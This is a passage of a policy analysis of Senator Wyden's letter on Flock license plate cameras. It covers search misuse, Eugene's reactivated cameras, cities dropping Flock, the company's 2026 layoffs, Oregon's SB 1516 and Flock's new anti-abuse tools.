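Most departments in Flock's network share their data and cannot check the reasons outside officers enter for their searches. Detecting suspicious searches would therefore require monitoring the whole network, and Wyden objected that Flock did not do this proactively. The company's chief communications officer had told the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police."

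That position is less reasonable for Flock than for a company that only sold cameras, because Flock also runs the database and was better placed than any single customer to see odd patterns in the searches. EFF's dataset contains 11.4 million nationwide searches, or about 62,000 a day. Even if only a tenth of them appeared in a small department's log, the department could not have read them all.

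From this Wyden concluded that abuse was "not only likely but inevitable." Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported Haley's reply that the letter offered "a series of hypotheticals" without support. But as a claim about the whole network, Wyden's conclusion needs little support, because even if only one search in a million were improper, EFF's dataset would contain about 11 of them. Not all of the abuses were hypothetical, either. *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (Nanguneri, 2026) cites an Oregon Law Center finding that in June 2025 agencies outside Oregon searched Oregon departments' networks hundreds of times on ICE's behalf.

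The same reasoning applies to any large police database, but few people would abolish driver's license records because some officer will eventually misuse them. A town's risk depends on its sharing settings. If it enrolls in the National Lookup Tool, an officer at any of thousands of agencies could misuse its data. Even if it shares with nobody, it still has to trust its own officers, anyone who has their passwords, and Flock.

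Even if abuse is inevitable, removing the cameras is justified only if the harm outweighs their benefit to a town and no milder measure would reduce that harm enough. Wyden argues neither point in his letter. He does not discuss stolen cars or missing people, or explain why a town shouldn't just leave the National Lookup Tool. His best argument against that option would probably be Flock's false assurance about Homeland Security, since a town that relies on a sharing setting is relying on Flock to describe it accurately. The letter's opening is more cautious than its ending and recommends only that communities "reevaluate" their decision to install the cameras.

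### Eugene

Eugene switched off its cameras before Wyden wrote the letter. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Timeline the brief troubled history of Flock cameras in Eugene Springfield* (2025), city manager Sarah Medary had signed a contract for 57 cameras in March 2025, using a state grant meant to fight organized retail theft. Police began installing them on May 6 without a press release and with nationwide searching turned on. Most residents learned about them from a newspaper article ten days later.

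By early June, the Postal Inspection Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had run nationwide searches that included Eugene's cameras. Neither was among the four agencies Flock named to Wyden. The searches reportedly concerned mail fraud, postal robbery and narcotics. Eugene police did random audits that summer but found these searches only in November, when they audited the whole period. The delay supports Wyden's point that a department can learn little from its own log.

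On July 1 the police left the National Lookup Tool and allowed only Oregon agencies to have access. This did not satisfy opponents, who spoke against the cameras at a police commission meeting on July 10 and started a petition two days later. Nearly 40 residents spoke against the cameras at a city council meeting in September.

On October 8, eight days before Wyden advised removal, the council voted unanimously to pause the cameras. KLCC (2025) reported that before the vote, Police Chief Chris Skinner defended them partly by pointing out that Wyden, like Skinner's own department, had worked with Flock to ensure that it followed Oregon's sanctuary law. On October 13, Medary said the cameras would be off within 24 hours.

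The contract lasted almost two months longer. On December 3, Ky Fireside, an organizer with Eyes Off Eugene, told the council that Flock's public data page for the city showed nearly 8,500 vehicles recorded in the previous 30 days. It should have shown none, because the cameras were supposed to be off. Skinner ended the contract two days later, citing the reactivation of a camera, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Flock activated camera during pause chief says pushing city to axe contract* (2025).

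Flock's spokesperson, Holly Beilin, said its maintenance system had automatically sent a technician, whose repair turned the camera back on. Beilin understood that this had happened to two cameras, while Skinner knew of only one. Pauses were so rare that Flock had no procedure for blocking repairs during them, though it has since added one.

Wyden's letter may have made it harder for Eugene to turn the cameras back on, but Skinner did not cite it when he ended the contract. The failure in Eugene also differed from those in the letter. Skinner knew of nobody who had accessed the data, and the problem was that the city could not rely on a camera to stay off after an instruction to turn it off.

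### Springfield, Bend and Tempe

Neighboring Springfield installed 25 cameras in September 2025 and promised to leave them off until the community had discussed them. Four days after Wyden's letter, its councilors asked staff to write a policy limiting the cameras' use instead of removing them. In November, police reported that one of the cameras had briefly turned on. The city announced the end of its contract on December 5, an hour after Eugene did. Its police chief, Jami Resch, said the department would look for plate readers that met its standards for data security and control.

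Wyden's influence is easier to trace in Bend, where his letter was part of the debate. The city's four cameras had been open to nationwide searches for the first three weeks of a pilot and then to agencies across Oregon, until complaints in December led police to share only with local departments. The council voted unanimously in January 2026 to turn them off. Mayor Melanie Kebler said the issue was on the agenda because constituents had raised it (Styer Martínez, 2026, *Bend is the latest Oregon city to turn off Flock cameras*). But The Source's *Bend will not renew Flock camera contract in May* reported that Councilor Mike Riley "agreed with the senator." Riley was worried that federal authorities might try to get the data, a concern the Latino Community Association had raised that evening.

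Bend's police also said they would look for another vendor. That fits the letter, which advised removing Flock's cameras, not plate readers in general. But a competitor's cameras could raise the same problem if the department shared their data as widely.

Tempe, Arizona, went further in August 2026, turning off its cameras and ruling out a replacement. The city had audited searches every month and found no misuse, and it had already stopped sharing data automatically with other agencies. Mayor Corey Woods acknowledged that the cameras had helped police but said that "the risk of misuse is too great" (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). His reasoning is close to Wyden's, but Wyden's letter does not weigh the cameras' benefits. Cave Creek, a more conservative town nearby, dropped Flock three hours later, partly because it could not guarantee residents'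 privacy once outside agencies could search its data. Neither town is reported to have cited Wyden.

Other places had more mixed motives. Winston, Oregon, gave up eight cameras that cost it $24,000 a year, and its police chief said looming budget problems made the choice clear (Higginbottom, 2026, *Another Oregon city ending its Flock cameras contract, despite reporting some success*). Josephine County canceled its contract for ten cameras after residents raised privacy concerns and vandals damaged some of them (Battaglia, 2026, *Josephine County drops Flock cameras over privacy concerns*).

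### How many places have left, and the layoffs

The anti-surveillance group DeFlock said in late August 2026 that more than 90 cities had moved to cancel or reject Flock contracts. A few days later, TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reported that Secure Justice, a privacy group in Oakland, had counted 214 cities and counties since 2021. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* covers counties, sheriffs and institutions as well as cities. It also includes suspensions and decisions not to renew, so some of its entries may be places that have only paused their cameras.

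Even the higher count, 214, is only about 4% of the 5,000 police departments that Wyden cited as customers. Ninety of the 214 ended their contracts in August 2026 alone, ten months after Wyden's letter. That same month, a Washington Post investigation found that more than 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers. News of officers tracking former partners is more likely than the letter to have triggered the August surge.

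On December 2, Flock announced that it was cutting 28% of its staff. A notice to Georgia labor officials listed cuts to 391 of 1,409 jobs, according to ABC News. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reported that the company had already shrunk its workforce in October through voluntary departures. Investors had valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April.

*Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026) reports that Flock said it needed to manage costs after slower growth. The company did not name police misuse as a cause, but an email to staff said that some of the year's challenges were "specific to Flock." In *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, Cox (2026) took the company's announcement as a tacit acknowledgment of the controversy. Lost contracts and potential customers who never signed probably contributed to the slowdown, but none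 of these accounts quantifies either effect.

### What the cameras do for police

According to company figures reported by Gioino, Flock's cameras helped solve about a million police cases and find some 10,000 missing people in the year to August 2026. A company spokesperson argued that when a city removes the cameras, cases take longer to solve and a child named in an Amber Alert may not come home. The figures do not measure how many of those cases police would have solved without the cameras.

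Eugene's police gave more detail, counting 64 times in four months when the cameras had been "instrumental" in an investigation, leading to 43 arrests. Two days after the council's vote, they credited the system with identifying a vehicle that led to seven arrests in a suspected burglary ring targeting Asian American households. Eugene's two-year contract cost $342,000, which is about $57,000 for four months, or about $1,300 per arrest. That is a low cost if the cameras made the arrests possible, but "instrumental" is the department's own judgment.

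The department also found that it recovered stolen vehicles 30% faster with the cameras than in the previous two years, and it concluded that the cameras might deter crime. This is better evidence than a list of successes because it has a baseline. But recovery times may have been falling for other reasons, and the police did not compare Eugene with a similar city that had no cameras. They said only that the downward trend was sharper than they would have expected from the earlier data.

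Police in the other places made similar claims on a smaller scale. Bend police credited four cameras with recovering at least $35,000 in stolen property, and Josephine County's sheriff said the cameras had helped solve crimes even as he dropped them. None of these claims comes from an independent evaluation. They are evidence that the cameras have some use, but they don't show how removing them would affect crime.

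### Oregon's law as an alternative

Removing a town's cameras does not protect its residents when they drive through the next town, but a state law can cover both towns. Oregon's Senate Bill 1516 of March 2026 goes well beyond the filter Wyden had negotiated.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) bars Oregon agencies from giving governments outside the state "unrestricted or ongoing access" to plate data, which appears to rule out enrolling in the National Lookup Tool. An Oregon agency can still share data relevant to a particular case, but it must log which outside agency requested the data and why. An officer in Texas would have to ask someone in Oregon, who could refuse. In a criminal case, the conduct must also be a crime in Oregon or closely equivalent to one, which should exclude most abortion investigations. A request to find a missing person would still qualify,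 so the Texas search might have too.

The law also addresses the auditing dispute. Vendors must give each department a searchable monthly record of who searched its data, when and for what stated purpose, and a quarterly record of searches run on behalf of other agencies. Departments have two days to publish each record or have the vendor do so. The law doesn't require anyone to verify the stated purposes, but residents can look for patterns. Fireside, who served on a legislative working group on plate readers, told Nanguneri that the public had found every misuse "that we found." The reactivated cameras in Eugene are one example.

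A person can sue a vendor that, intentionally or through gross negligence, improperly shares or uses their data. Fireside doubted that many people could afford to sue, since they would need a lawyer willing to work on contingency. The right to sue vendors also does little about the searches Wyden described, in which the person misusing the data was usually a police officer.

Encryption is the most disputed part of the law. Contracts must require "end-to-end encryption," but the law does not define the term. In the strict sense, only the police would hold the key, and Flock could not read the data. That would be hard to reconcile with a service in which Flock's software searches records stored in its own cloud. A vendor might argue that it is enough to encrypt data on its way from the camera to the company's servers. Fireside feared that vendors would try to get around the requirement, which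 was meant to keep the data from them.

Departments with existing contracts had to follow the rules on permitted uses, retention and logging immediately, but they do not have to add the required contract terms, such as encryption, until they renew. Flock praised the law for setting rules while preserving the technology's ability to help solve crimes.

Congress had set no comparable rules when Hawley opened his investigation on August 26, 2026, the day Tempe and Cave Creek dropped Flock. He wrote to Langley that "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built." Hours later, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised a bill to stop Flock and what he called AI mass surveillance. A federal judge ruled in October that an officer needed a warrant to search Flock's network. If other judges follow that ruling, the courts could impose a stricter limit than either Oregon's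 law or Flock's settings.

### Flock's changes of 2026

Flock no longer leaves auditing entirely to its customers. A spokesperson said in August that the company's Audit Assistance tool reviews every search and flags unusual activity for administrators. This partly addresses Wyden's complaint, since software can check far more searches than a police department can. The tool should easily catch an officer who looks up the same car every night, but it would probably miss a single search with a plausible false reason.

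The tool relies on an administrator, as does Flock's review of searches without case codes. The University of Georgia's police department found in an internal investigation that an IT employee with administrative access had run 85 unauthorized searches, some of them about a hit-and-run involving his wife. Reviewing flagged searches also takes work. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, examined 758 searches and marked 85 for closer scrutiny, then found that some of those were from homicide and stolen-car investigations.

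In December Flock promised another product to prevent misuse, due within weeks, but did not say how it would work. That promise, along with mandatory MFA and case codes, makes it harder to maintain Wyden's 2025 claim that the company is "uninterested" in preventing abuse, but does not show that the company can prevent it.

The shorter retention period reduces the harm from a bad search even when nobody detects it. Flock's new seven-day default is much stricter than Oregon's 30-day limit. If every department had used it in May 2025, the Texas sergeant's second search, which went back a month, would have missed about three weeks of the woman's movements. His first search went back only one week and would have returned about the same results. Existing customers don't have to adopt the new default, so thousands of departments may still hold a month of records.
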